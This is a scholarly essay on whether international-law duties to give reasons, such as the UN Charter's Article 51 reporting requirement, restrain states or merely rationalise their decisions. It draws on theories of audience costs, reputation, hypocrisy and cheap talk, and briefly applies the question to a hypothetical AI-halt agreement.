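# Does a duty to justify restrain states or only rationalise their decisions?

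## What a duty to give legal reasons is, and what restraint would mean

International law leaves many decisions to the state that wants to act. A government can conclude that a treaty condition holds and act on that conclusion before other governments learn of it. Some treaties require the state to report what it did, and sometimes also to explain why the act is lawful. Some scholars think that having to explain restrains states, because public reasons expose a government to penalties and limit what it can do next. Others think it changes nothing, because officials write the reasons after the government has decided.

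The best-known duty of this kind is in Article 51 of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations. The Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and the two accepted exceptions are force authorised by the UN Security Council and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. It requires that measures of self-defence "shall be immediately reported to the Security Council". For example, the United States struck leaders of Iran's Quds Force in Iraq on 2 January 2020 and sent the Council a letter invoking self-defence on 8 January, according to the Lieber Institute's *The UN Soleimani Report and the U.S. Article 51 Notification*.

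Green (2015), in *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions*, points out that the article's short reporting sentence prescribes no form and, on a strict reading, does not even name the state that must report. In practice the state claiming self-defence reports, usually in a letter from its ambassador. The French text, which is equally authentic, refers only to bringing the measures to the Council's notice. Nothing in the sentence obliges the state to explain why the attack on it counted as an armed attack, to supply evidence, or to argue that its response was necessary and proportionate, as lawful self-defence must be. The drafters had stronger wording available in the Dumbarton Oaks proposals of 1944, an early plan for the UN, which would have kept the Council "fully informed" of regional security measures, including those still "in contemplation". They did not use that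 wording in Article 51. Some commentators still read a duty to supply evidence into the article, but on the text Green seems plainly right that it contains none.

A state that sends no letter faces few consequences. Green reports that most writers think lawful self-defence stays lawful without one, since otherwise an aggressor would benefit from its victim's failure to report. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, could apply only customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of states' consistent practice. It held that customary law does not make reporting a condition of lawfulness, but that a missing report may count as evidence that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. The Council does not routinely examine the letters, and Green found no formal Council decision between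 1998 and 2013 that referred directly to one.

The state sending each letter has concluded on its own that an armed attack occurred, and has acted before any joint body looked at the matter. When one state finds, without a joint decision, that a treaty condition holds, it makes a *unilateral determination*. Judges can later disagree with the state, because Article 51 applies if an armed attack occurs, whatever the state believes. Schill and Briese (2009) note in *If the State Considers* that the ICJ appeared to give the United States no latitude on this point in the *Oil Platforms* case, which concerned American attacks on Iranian installations.

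A *self-judging clause* goes further by letting the state that invokes it decide whether its conditions hold. The wording usually determines whether a clause is self-judging. Schill and Briese take their example from a 1986 convention in which France and Djibouti promised each other help in criminal cases. A state may refuse help if the offence is not punishable in both countries, which anyone can check in the two criminal codes. It may also refuse if it "considers" that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and there its own view is what counts. Eichberger's *Self-judgment in international law* (2024) gives the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as the standard case. That exception covers action that a party "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Since *Nicaragua*, judges have presumed that a clause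 without such words is not self-judging, even when it concerns national security.

A *reason-giving duty* is a legal obligation to give other states, an international body or the public a legal justification. A legal justification is a state's statement that its act is lawful, together with the rule and facts it relies on. Such duties are exceptions. Keitner (2018) believes that states face a real expectation to explain themselves, but concedes in *Explaining International Acts* that international law does not generally require public justification. Without such a duty, a state whose act fits badly with accepted rules can offer a legal argument, offer a policy reason, or stay silent. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, Britain argued that the law permits humanitarian intervention in some circumstances, while the United States listed the special features of the case and avoided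 announcing any legal doctrine. A reason-giving duty would have ruled out both the American approach and silence.

### Reasons, notice, consultation and review

Treaties place other duties on states that act alone, and it is easy to credit reason-giving with their effects.

A duty of notice obliges a state to tell others that it has acted or is about to. On its text alone, Article 51 is a duty of notice. A state meets it by stating that it has invoked self-defence, and by Green's account, Germany's letter about its part in the 2001 intervention in Afghanistan did little more than that. Green considers it typical of the letters states sent between 1998 and 2013, most of which contain little factual or legal detail. States that give more detail do so by choice, and they usually describe the attack they are answering, not the law.

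A duty of consultation obliges a state to discuss its actions with others. Schill and Briese quote an article of the treaty establishing the European Community under which members had to consult each other if one of them took emergency measures during war or serious internal disturbance. The purpose was to agree on steps that would keep the common market working. A member could meet that duty without claiming that its measures were lawful or getting anyone's consent.

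Review means that a court, panel or other body examines the stated reasons and can reject them. It can be very light. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ applied good faith review to France's use of the self-judging clause about essential interests. Under this standard, judges examine whether the state acted rationally and used the clause for its purpose, not whether its finding was correct. Eichberger considers even this a large shift, because it lets judges review decisions that states had claimed were theirs alone to make. He describes how some states have since drafted clauses meant to prevent any review by judges.

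Reasons and review reinforce each other. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ took its statement of the American claim from the two letters that Washington had sent to the Security Council, although it also had the American pleadings. Jean Combacau, a French lawyer whom Green quotes, argued in 1986 for a procedure under Article 51 in which the state would send the Council arguments that the conditions of self-defence existed, and the Council would decide whether they did. But a treaty can require reasons without giving anyone the power to reject them, and restraint is harder to argue for in that case. Any effect must then come from what officials expect others to think or do, or from what happens inside the government while they prepare the statement.

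The distinction also matters for evidence. Suppose a treaty requires thirty days of consultation and a written justification, and states under it act a month later than they otherwise would. The consultation period explains the whole delay, and the written reasons may have contributed nothing.

### Restraint and rationalisation

From here on, *restraint* means a difference that the duty makes to whether, when, how or for how long a state acts. The comparison is with the same state in the same crisis, under the same substantive rules, but without the duty to explain. Keeping these conditions the same separates the effect of the duty from other reasons for holding back. Many governments refrain from attacking a neighbour because the Charter forbids it or because the neighbour would retaliate, and neither fact shows that a duty to explain has any effect.

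An invented case shows the four forms. Rockets land in a border town. The army has a plan to strike twelve sites across the frontier that night and to hold a strip of foreign territory for a year. Without a reason-giving duty, the government would approve the plan as it stands. With one, the foreign ministry has to write down which rule permits the operation and on what facts, and several things might follow:

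- The ministry cannot establish who fired the rockets, and the government calls the operation off (whether).
- The government waits four days for radar data that it can cite (when).
- It strikes the four sites that it can link to the rockets and drops the other eight (how).
- It strikes as planned but, having named the rocket fire as its ground, withdraws when the fire stops (how long).

A researcher who counts only cancelled operations will miss the delayed, narrowed and shortened ones, and those may well be more common.

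A *rationalisation* is a justification written for a decision already made, with no effect on that decision. In the invented case, the army hits all twelve sites that night, a lawyer drafts the letter in the morning, and the occupation lasts its year. The American letter of January 2020 came six days after the strike, but the date alone does not make it a rationalisation, since officials who knew they would have to write it could have shaped the operation accordingly. Involving lawyers before a decision does not prove restraint either, if their task is to justify what the minister has already settled. Rapp (2022), in *Justifying force*, studied Britain's intervention at Suez in 1956 and the American one in Grenada in 1983, and concluded that decision-makers seek legal justifications in preference to other kinds. He argues that states do this even when the legal case is tenuous and takes time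 and resources to build. That shows that governments value legal cover, but not whether seeking it changed what they did.

A *pretext* is a stated reason that is not the reason for which the state acts. The term concerns the state's sincerity, while restraint and rationalisation concern the effect of giving reasons. A government may therefore shrink its operation to fit an insincere reason, or write a truthful letter that changes nothing.

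### Why letters cannot settle the question

When a duty to justify stops an action altogether, nobody writes a letter about it. The cases that would best show restraint are therefore missing from the record that researchers find easiest to read.

Suppose governments seriously contemplate 100 military actions over some period, and the reporting duty deters 30 of them. The other 70 go ahead, and each government sends a letter justifying its action. An observer who reads the letters finds 70 justifications for 70 actions and no evidence of restraint, although the duty prevented 30 actions. The letters would look the same if governments had contemplated only 70 actions and the duty had deterred none.

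| | The duty restrains | The duty does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions contemplated | 100 | 70 |
| Actions dropped because of the duty | 30 | 0 |
| Letters sent | 70 | 70 |

The quality of the letters can also mislead. Suppose that 40 of the 100 plans rest on a weak legal case, and that the 30 deterred plans all come from those 40. Ten weak letters still reach the Council. A critic could cite them as proof that the duty does not stop bad claims, even though in this example it stopped three quarters of the plans with a weak legal case.

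The opposite error is to assume that the duty restrained every state that did not use force. Suppose the 100 contemplated actions were among 200 border incidents, and the governments in the other 100 never considered using force. An observer who sees 70 military responses would credit the duty with 130 cases of restraint, when the true figure is 30. Article 51 letters can lead to this mistake because states also send them before any military response. Green counted 41 such letters between 1998 and 2013, and in 39 of them the state only reserved a general right to defend itself. If no force followed, the government may never have intended any, so the duty may not have restrained it.

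In practice nobody knows the 100, and even the 70 is uncertain. Green could find no major conflict dataset that records the legal claims states make, so he started with an Uppsala dataset and removed purely internal conflicts and force that the Council had authorised. He estimated that states made 141 claims of self-defence between 1998 and 2013, but calls this figure highly speculative. He found 200 reports for the same years, more than the number of claims because some governments write repeatedly about a single conflict (Iraq alone sent 106). Researchers have catalogued more than 400 "apparent" Article 51 communications from 1945 through 2018, according to Harvard Law School's *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self defense and state silence*.

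A missing letter is ambiguous as well. The state may not have acted, may have acted covertly, or may have acted openly and neglected the duty. Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters* lists possible reasons why Syria, Israel and Kenya did not write, including oversight, a wish for deniability, and a preference for not having to defend the action in writing. A government with that last motive finds the duty burdensome but has acted anyway. Other governments' silence is also hard to interpret. HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on law and armed conflict, cautions against giving it legal weight, because apparently not all states learn of these letters at the time.

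Better evidence would come from discarded plans and the legal advice that stopped them. Governments keep both secret, at least at first, so that their lawyers can be candid. Keitner describes a British case in which a tribunal upheld the refusal to release legal advice about a 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed two British citizens. Researchers rely mostly on archives, official inquiries and participants' memories, which cover a few large and controversial decisions much better than they cover operations that a government quietly abandoned.

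The same problem would arise under an agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Suppose several states agree on *capability triggers*, levels of AI ability that oblige the parties to stop or limit training once a system reaches them. Suppose too that no joint body can decide whether a system has reached one, because the parties never created such a body or its members cannot agree. Each state then decides for itself. Its finding that a trigger has been reached, has not been reached or no longer applies is a *halt determination*, and the agreement might oblige the state to publish its legal reasons for it. Restraint would then mean that the duty to publish reasons leads a government to make a different determination from the one it would otherwise have made, or to make it later or for a shorter time. Much of the evidence would be test results that companies and governments have reason to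 keep secret, and there would be far fewer than a hundred cases to compare, perhaps only one.

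## The view that public justification restrains states

Scholars who think that public justification restrains states assume that a government changes what it does now because it expects other people to hold its stated reason against it later. They do not assume that the reason is honest. The theories differ over who those people are (voters, treaty partners, allies, fellow diplomats) and what they can do to the government. Most of the theories were first developed to explain something other than a duty to give reasons, such as military threats or the enlargement of the European Union, so applying them to a state that must explain its own act requires further argument.

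### Voters who remember what the leader said

An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces, at home or abroad, for departing from a public commitment. The idea became prominent through Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a military crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side gives up or attacks. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. In the standard version, summarised in *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, domestic audiences penalise leaders who back out of a crisis they started. Leaders foresee this, so one who does not intend to fight has a reason not to threaten in public. An adversary therefore learns something about a leader's real intentions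 from a public threat.

This argument extends to legal justification if a stated reason takes the place of the threat. In the invented border case, the government gives the rocket fire as its reason for acting. If the army stays after the fire stops, opposition politicians can quote that statement in parliament, and a government that expects this may plan a shorter operation from the start.

The same logic can also lengthen the operation. If the government had announced that it would hold the strip until it had destroyed the armed group, leaving early would break its commitment. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, finds that in some circumstances audience costs are so large, compared with the approval a president loses by fighting, that presidents would choose a war they will not win. Audience costs therefore hold leaders to whatever they committed to in public,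 and restrain them only if they committed to a limit.

The mechanism also needs an audience that hears the reason, remembers it, and can punish the leader. An ambassador's letter to the Security Council may never reach such an audience. Experimenters have since tested whether voters punish leaders as the theory supposes, but voters can punish only the breaches they hear about.

### Treaty partners who update their opinion

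Other governments may care less about consistency than about whether the state will keep its next promise. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) assumes that states care only about their own interests. A reputation for keeping the law helps such a state by making its promises more credible and letting it extract larger concessions in negotiations.

Observers do not mark a state up or down for every act. They compare what it did with what they expected, and the expectation depends on how much compliance would cost it. Guzman supposes that observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as that costs no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation only up to a smaller amount Y. Put X at 20 and Y at 8, purely for illustration:

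- Compliance costs 12. Observers expect the state with the good reputation to comply, so a breach damages it. They expect the other state to defect, so compliance improves its standing.
- Compliance costs 30. Observers expect both states to defect. A breach teaches them nothing new and carries no reputational penalty.
- Compliance costs nothing. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Keeping it earns neither of them any credit.

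The simple model assumes that observers know what the state stood to gain, and it does not cover ambiguous rules, where a legal justification could matter most. Observers who are unsure whether a state broke a vague rule can still check the facts it cited. If it claimed to have radar evidence and none exists, they learn more about how far to trust its promises than they would have from its silence.

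Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, goes further and treats legal rhetoric as a costly signal. The idea comes from Michael Spence's work on education, in which employers can infer something about a worker from a degree because good workers obtain one more easily than bad ones. A state that signals willingness to comply gains a reputation for cooperation if it complies and damages its reputation if it does not. A state that plans to cheat therefore stands to lose more by saying the same words. Guzman adds that legal argument takes money and officials' time, since states litigate, monitor each other and defend their own conduct. That expense seems less important to me than the loss of reputation, because honest and dishonest states both bear it.

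Guzman concedes that reputation has limits. It puts "a thumb on the scale", and stronger interests can outweigh it, more often in national security than in trade. A state may also have separate reputations in separate fields, in which case it will protect the one that brings it future bargains. In an earlier article, quoted in Hughes's *How States Persuade* (2020), Guzman says that most compliance occurs in repeated dealings with small stakes, and that international law is least likely to be relevant to subjects such as the laws of war and arms control. Article 51 governs such a subject. Anyone who relies on reputation to argue that states are restrained therefore has to look for that restraint in the smaller and more doubtful uses of force, where the gain does not outweigh everything else.

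### Principles that critics can quote back

A hypocrisy cost is the penalty a state suffers when its conduct contradicts a principle it has publicly invoked. It differs from Guzman's reputational loss because the principle need not be a legal promise, and the loss need not concern future treaties. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) asks why a unipole, a state with far more power than any other, often fails to get its way. She answers in part that power works better when others accept it as legitimate, and only they can confer that legitimacy. The powerful state therefore has to appeal to principles they share. If it then breaks those principles without restraint, they may withdraw their acceptance, and the state has to buy or force the cooperation it used to get more easily.

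Finnemore calls hypocrisy a double-edged sword, since judicious hypocrisy also lets a state combine its ideals with its interests. In 2013, after Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had leaked secret American documents, Finnemore and Henry Farrell, another political scientist, argued that hypocrisy is central to how the United States gets other countries to accept its actions as legitimate. Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) reproduces their argument. They held that hypocrisy matters more for the United States than for other hypocrites because the United States built the order in which most of the world lives. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, thinks in retrospect that they exaggerated the damage the leaks did. If he is right, even a spectacular exposure can harm a powerful state less than the theory suggests.

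For public justification to restrain a state, the state must also still profess the principle. In *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Finnemore describe how American presidents traditionally pretended not to know about the bad behaviour of key allies, and argue that Donald Trump is too crude to keep up the pretence. A government that stops pretending gives up the benefits of hypocrisy, but its critics also lose the words they could have quoted back at it. A duty to give reasons partly prevents this, because the state has to invoke some rule. The United States had announced no legal doctrine over Kosovo, so its critics had less to quote the next time it declined to intervene somewhere.

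### Arguments that bind the person who makes them

Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) describes a case in which governments' past statements seem to have constrained them. After 1989 the countries of central and eastern Europe asked to join what became the European Union. Several existing members stood to lose farm subsidies, regional funds or influence, and any member could veto an entrant. Schimmelfennig argues that the applicants would have got only association agreements if bargaining power alone had decided the matter. But the members had spent decades describing their project as a community of all Europe's liberal democracies, and supporters of enlargement reminded them of this. The reluctant governments could not openly refuse without disowning what they had said, so they gave way.

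Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. A state endorses a general standard, perhaps because doing so has little consequence at the time. An opponent later shows that the standard requires something the state does not want to do. The state cannot reject the standard without losing standing in a group it values, so it goes along without changing its mind. The conditions are demanding because the standard has to be clear, the state has to have endorsed it already, and it has to care what the group thinks. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that enlargement served the existing members' long-term interests anyway, in which case the embarrassment explains much less of their decision.

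Entrapment depends on what a state has said in the past, but Jon Elster, a social theorist who compared constitutional assemblies, was interested in what a speaker can say in the first place. A delegate who says "this suits me" persuades nobody in a public debate, so he looks for a principle that sounds impartial. He cannot choose one that fits his interest perfectly, because listeners would see through it. Once he has stated a principle, he also has to stick to it when it later works against him. The proposal he defends may therefore be fairer than the one he wanted. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy.

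In the border case, the government would like to say that it may strike across a frontier whenever it feels threatened, but its neighbour could use the same rule the next day. The foreign ministry therefore looks for a narrower rule, such as one that lets a state strike those who are firing on it. That rule does not cover eight of the twelve sites. Here the need to state a rule for everyone restrains the government, even if no one catches it lying.

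Elster thought publicity had drawbacks as well as benefits. He contrasted the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors, with the French constituent assembly that began in 1789 and debated before spectators. Speakers who have taken a position before a crowd find it harder to change their minds, as do the leaders Fearon describes. Giving reasons in public may therefore improve a government's first proposal but make the government more stubborn afterwards.

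In his work on treaty interpretation and Security Council debates, Ian Johnstone argues that legal argument takes place within an interpretive community, a loose group of officials, lawyers and scholars who share an idea of what counts as a competent argument. The people who negotiate and run a treaty form its inner part, and the wider profession forms its outer part. A state cannot decide alone whether its claim counts as good law. If it wants support, it has to argue in terms that this group accepts, and some acts are very hard to defend in those terms.

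Hughes gives some support to this view. An uncontroversial legal claim needs little more than a stock phrase or an article number, while a contentious one "demands cogent argument", so a weak case takes more work to defend. But the states Hughes studies acted against the usual understanding of the law and argued their case anyway. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia combined legal argument with lies that first denied, then excused and then explained what it had done. The interpretive community affected what Moscow said about Crimea, but nothing in this sequence suggests that it affected the decision to annex it.

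### How a pretext could restrain the state that uses it

The mechanisms discussed so far all seem weakest against a government that lies about its aims and does not expect to care if it is caught. Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, argues that public justification can restrain even this government, partly because the lie succeeds.

Goodman writes about unilateral humanitarian intervention, the use of force to stop atrocities in another country without the Security Council's authorisation. Most states and scholars hold that the UN Charter forbids it. Goodman counts more than 133 states, with about 80 per cent of the world's population, that had rejected legalising it in the preceding five years. The chief objection to legalising it is that aggressors would use the new rule as a pretext. Jane Stromseth, one of the lawyers Goodman answers, says that another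 legal basis for force would give states already determined to fight another theory for justifying themselves.

Goodman replies that a pretext can restrain the government that uses it. Suppose a government wants a war for territory or dominance, but the law allows only humanitarian reasons. To fight, it has to win over its own soldiers, legislators and voters, so it talks about massacres and refugees and says little about land. Many listeners believe it, some of its own officials come to believe it too, and people whose expertise fits the stated purpose gain influence over policy. The public now judges the operation by whether it protects the victims, and the government has given it no reason to accept heavy casualties to annex a province. The public counts a settlement that brings the refugees home as a success, even though it defeats the purpose for which the government wanted the war.

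He bases this on two bodies of research. One concerns "blowback", Jack Snyder's term for what happens when leaders sell a policy with exaggerated ideas and then cannot escape them. Snyder's examples come largely from the history of empires. Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, could tell his rhetoric from reality, but many of his supporters could not, and he sometimes felt obliged to act on the rhetoric. In Germany before 1914, nationalists who believed the official myths were appalled when their government seemed weak over Morocco.

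The other body of research counts militarised interstate disputes, confrontations short of war in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers classify each dispute by whether the state seeking change openly demanded territory, a different policy or a different regime. Goodman draws on John Vasquez and Marie Henehan's study of disputes between 1816 and 1992, which gives these probabilities of escalation to war.

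| States in the dispute | All disputes | Territory | Policy | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers | 24.6% | 42.0% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| A major and a minor power | 20.6% | 47.8% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Two minor powers | 14.7% | 23.5% | 5.0% | 13.3% |

Disputes over territory lead to war far more often than other types of dispute, though the figure for regime disputes between two minor powers is not statistically significant. Goodman infers that if the law pushes a government to present its quarrel as one about how a regime treats its people, it moves the quarrel towards the types of dispute that lead to war less often.

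The table alone does not support that inference. It has no humanitarian category, so Goodman uses regime disputes as the closest match, though the researchers coded Kosovo mainly as a dispute about policy. He calls his inferences speculative. The pattern could also arise because states that demand territory may want it more than other states want a change of regime, and a government that wants a province will still want it after it starts talking about refugees. Changing the stated reason for a dispute lowers the risk only if it changes domestic politics, so the argument depends on blowback.

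In most of the blowback cases, the public pushed towards war. Palmerston's followers and the German nationalists wanted their governments to be tougher. Goodman's argument depends on humanitarian rhetoric having the opposite effect, and it might not. A public that has heard for months that a foreign ruler is a murderer could demand his removal and refuse any settlement that leaves him in power. Kosovo supports Goodman better. He cites Michael Mandelbaum's list of the concessions NATO made to end the bombing: the UN received ultimate authority over the province, NATO dropped its earlier demand for a referendum, and NATO's forces got free movement in Kosovo but not in the rest of Yugoslavia. One war cannot settle the question, though, and NATO's members had other reasons to want it to end.

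The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the obvious counterexample, but both sides use it as evidence. DAWN, an advocacy group concerned with the Middle East, calls it the most notorious case of a state using civilian protection as a pretext. Goodman's evidence suggests that the American government justified the war to the public mainly on the grounds of weapons and terrorism. He cites polls in which only small minorities would have supported invading to free the Iraqi people. According to Cryer and Simester, Tony Blair's moral case rested on Saddam Hussein's human rights record, but the British government's legal case relied on Security Council resolutions and did not mention humanitarian intervention. If humanitarian reasons only supplemented other justifications, Iraq is a poor test of what happens when a government must rely on them.

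Goodman's argument could fail in other ways. Alexandrescu (2025), in *The Wartime Justification Trajectory*, treats a war's legitimacy as shifting with events on the ground, political rhetoric and public reaction. A government that can change its stated reason a few months into a war is not bound by the expectations its first reason created. Snyder also expects the strength of blowback to vary with the type of regime. Finally, Goodman's argument is about only one kind of reason. Under present law, governments usually claim self-defence, which encourages the public to be afraid. I expect this to make escalation easier. If so, whether a duty to justify restrains states depends on which reasons the law lets them give.

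### A threshold model

A simple calculation shows when penalties for bad reasons could change a decision. Let *g* be what the state gains by acting, after its military and other costs. Let *p* be the chance that somebody who matters notices that the justification was bad, or that the state later broke it. Let *L* be what the state loses in that case. The state acts if

*g* > *p* × *L*.

In an invented example, the loss *L* is 30 and, without a reason-giving duty, its probability *p* is 0.2, so the expected loss is 6. The duty puts a rule and some facts on record, where rivals and journalists can check them. This raises *p* to 0.6 and the expected loss to 18. The duty therefore stops an action worth 10. An action worth 25 goes ahead either way, and an action worth 4 would not go ahead even without the duty.

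So the duty changes only the decisions about actions worth between 6 and 18. The size of that band depends on *L*:

| *L* | Expected loss without the duty (*p* = 0.2) | Expected loss with it (*p* = 0.6) | Gains for which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 18 | 6 to 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

If *L* is near zero, the duty has almost no effect even if it raises *p* to certainty, because everyone notices the bad reason but nobody does anything about it. DAWN has such cases in mind when it says that states too powerful to be held accountable are very likely to use civilian protection as a pretext. The two views disagree mostly about the size of *L*.

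The duty also has little effect when *p* is already high. If journalists would scrutinise the reasons for an open invasion anyway, the duty might raise *p* from 0.9 to 0.95 and the expected loss from 27 to 28.5. It should matter more for smaller acts that a government could otherwise leave unexplained.

In the model, the duty can also lead a government to narrow an operation instead of cancelling it. Suppose a strike on twelve sites is worth 10 and a strike on only the four sites that the government can link to the rockets is worth 4. The smaller strike is easier to defend, so its *p* is 0.05 without the duty and 0.1 with it. Without the duty, the full strike yields 10 − 6 = 4 and the smaller one 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the government strikes all twelve sites. With the duty, the full strike yields 10 − 18 = −8 and the smaller one 4 − 3 = 1, so it strikes only the four.

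Two complications weaken the model's case for restraint. First, *L* is not really constant. With Guzman's X at 20, observers expect a state to break the rule for a gain of 25, so the reputational part of *L* disappears for the actions that are hardest to stop. Second, the duty may improve the justification. If having to write one leads a state like Finnemore's judicious hypocrite to a respectable argument that cuts *L* from 30 to 8, its expected loss at *p* = 0.6 is 4.8, less than the 6 it faced without the duty.

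The model also leaves out what happens inside the government. Elster's delegate drops a proposal because he can find no impartial argument for it, and Goodman's public changes what the government can do next. Both could happen without anyone catching the state in a bad argument.

### Predictions that a sceptic would deny

Governments can be expected to send letters full of legal language, some of them bad, whether the duty to justify restrains them or only rationalises their decisions. Anyone who believes that it restrains them therefore has to predict something more.

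If public justification restrains states, then, all else being equal, we would expect states that take on a duty to give reasons to drop some doubtful operations with modest gains but continue vital ones. Most of the change would be among governments that depend on allies, aid or future treaties. A sceptic would expect no change for any kind of operation or government.

If this view is right, plans should also change while officials draft the justification. Researchers with access to government lawyers' papers should find that some objections altered the operation. Sceptics also expect lawyers to be involved, but they expect the plan to stay the same.

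If public justification restrains states, the reason a state gives for an intervention should help to predict when it ends. A state that cited rocket fire should leave sooner after the rockets stop than one that cited a general threat from the region, provided the interventions are of similar value to the two states. Britain's stated aim at Suez in 1956, to separate the Israeli and Egyptian armies, allows one test of this.

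If having to justify their decisions restrains governments, we would expect them to sometimes make an effort to get a better reason for war, or to avoid giving an opponent one. Gurantz (2024) describes states that provoke military confrontations, instigate turmoil or engineer diplomatic breakdowns to create an excuse for immediate war, and discusses how an opponent might deny them the excuse. This effort would be wasted if excuses were always available and made no difference. A sceptic can reply that a staged incident rallies soldiers and voters, whatever it does for the legal case, so better evidence would be a government that postponed or abandoned an attack because it failed to get its incident.

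Goodman's argument implies that, among governments that wanted a war for the same selfish reason, those that presented it to their own people as a rescue should settle earlier and for less. A sceptic should find this prediction the hardest to accept.

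## The view that justification is cheap talk written after the fact

Anyone who doubts that legal arguments make a difference has to explain why governments bother with them. The usual answer is that the arguments are *cheap talk*, statements that bind no one and have no direct consequences for the speaker, so dishonest speakers can make them as easily as honest ones. On this view, a government decides what it wants to do, and its lawyers then write the justification.

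### Why a state with no respect for law would still talk about it

The best-known version of the argument began as a reply to critics of realism, the view that power and self-interest explain what states do. The critics object that if realism were true, leaders would not make moral and legal arguments, because nobody would believe them. Leaders make such arguments constantly, so the critics conclude that realism is false. Posner and Goldsmith (2000), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, a working paper that a law journal published two years later, deny that this follows. They argue that legal talk can persist "in equilibrium" among states with no wish to obey the law, because each state does best by talking this way when the others do.

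One of their explanations is signalling. A government cannot easily see whether another state is politically unstable or hostile, and it will be slower to make agreements with a state it suspects of being either. If well-disposed states habitually give legal reasons for their acts, a hostile state has good reason to copy them, since a paragraph of law takes little effort to write and leaving it out would attract suspicion. Once every state gives legal reasons, they no longer distinguish hostile states from the rest, a result economists call pooling. The practice can survive even if nobody believes the reasons, because the first government to stop giving them would stand out.

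In the border case, a government that only wants the rockets to stop and one that wants the strip of land would send the Security Council the same letter.

Posner and Goldsmith's other explanation is coordination. Two navies that patrol the same strait do not want to collide. If one announces that it will keep to the northern channel, the other can believe it, because neither gains from deception. Posner and Goldsmith add that moral and legal vocabulary is useful even to parties with no moral concerns. The navies need words for what each expects of the other and for departures from it, and "agreement" and "breach" serve well. An admiral who complains of a breach is warning the other side which conduct will bring retaliation.

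Posner and Goldsmith conclude that moral and legal rhetoric results from strategic incentives, not from a desire to comply. If they are right, researchers cannot infer from the amount of legal argument that law influenced anyone. I think this permanently rules out one bad argument for restraint.

The cheap-talk view does not show that restraint is absent. Guzman assumes states as selfish as Posner and Goldsmith's and still derives restraint. He disagrees with them about how much a state loses by giving a bad justification, the *L* of the threshold model. Even in their coordination story, states change course because of what another state said, as when the second navy uses the southern channel.

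Goldsmith and Posner built on the paper in their 2005 book *The Limits of International Law*, which drew much criticism. In a 2021 essay they judged that the book had aged well. They wrote that its sceptical, social-scientific method had become a normal way of studying international law, while the idealistic view it attacked could not explain the turmoil in world politics. They are assessing their own book, and the turmoil supports them less than they suggest. It shows that states break important rules, but not whether a duty to give reasons changed the timing or size of any breach.

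### Rules that support opposite conclusions

Pooling works only if insincere states can find a justification when they need one. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, gave a reason to think they always can in his 1989 book *From Apology to Utopia*. He argues that a legal claim between states has to meet two conflicting demands. It has to be concrete, resting on what states actually do and accept, because otherwise it is only the lawyer's own morality. It also has to be normative, binding states whether they like it or not, because otherwise it only describes power. Lawyers therefore look like apologists for the strong when they stay close to practice and utopian when they depart from it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2021), a review of a book on how states have justified war, Wouter De Rycke concludes from this that the lawyer ends up expressing a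 political position in legal terms.

In the border case, the government says that states have struck armed groups across frontiers for decades, so the law must permit it. Its neighbour answers that the habits of strong states are not law, and that the Charter protects its territory whatever they do. The government replies that no state could accept a rule that left its towns under rocket fire. The neighbour replies that a rule which gives way whenever a state finds it inconvenient is not a rule. Both have argued from what states accept and from what binds them regardless, each switching when the other challenged it, and neither has made a professional mistake.

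Koskenniemi argues that even a clear rule has a purpose and exceptions, which a competent lawyer can use to argue against its wording. In an epilogue to a 2005 reissue of the book, however, he stressed that institutions have settled preferences, so the outcome of a dispute may be easy to predict even when both sides have respectable arguments. This weakens the sceptics' use of him, because a foreign ministry may be able to construct an argument for anything and still know which arguments its allies will refuse to repeat.

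### Law that gives permission

Hurd (2016), in *The permissive power of the ban on war*, argues that the ban does not fit the usual picture, in which law separates lawful acts from unlawful ones and discourages the unlawful ones. He thinks the Charter changed the terms on which states can justify war politically, but did not end war. By making self-defence a lawful category, it gave governments an endorsed reason to fight. He therefore sees no reason to expect fewer wars after 1945, only different justifications for them, and he thinks that is what happened. Almost every government now cites self-defence when it explains its wars, and the older justifications have nearly vanished.

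The category has also grown. In 1945 the American delegation discussed whether states should be able to strike before an attack, and one of its members, Harold Stassen, recorded that the delegation had deliberately left this out. Governments and scholars nevertheless came to accept force against an "imminent" attack, borrowing the test from American diplomatic letters about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The United States also extended the category to force used after an attack when it bombed Libya in 1986, about ten days after a bomb exploded in a Berlin discotheque, and called this self-defence.

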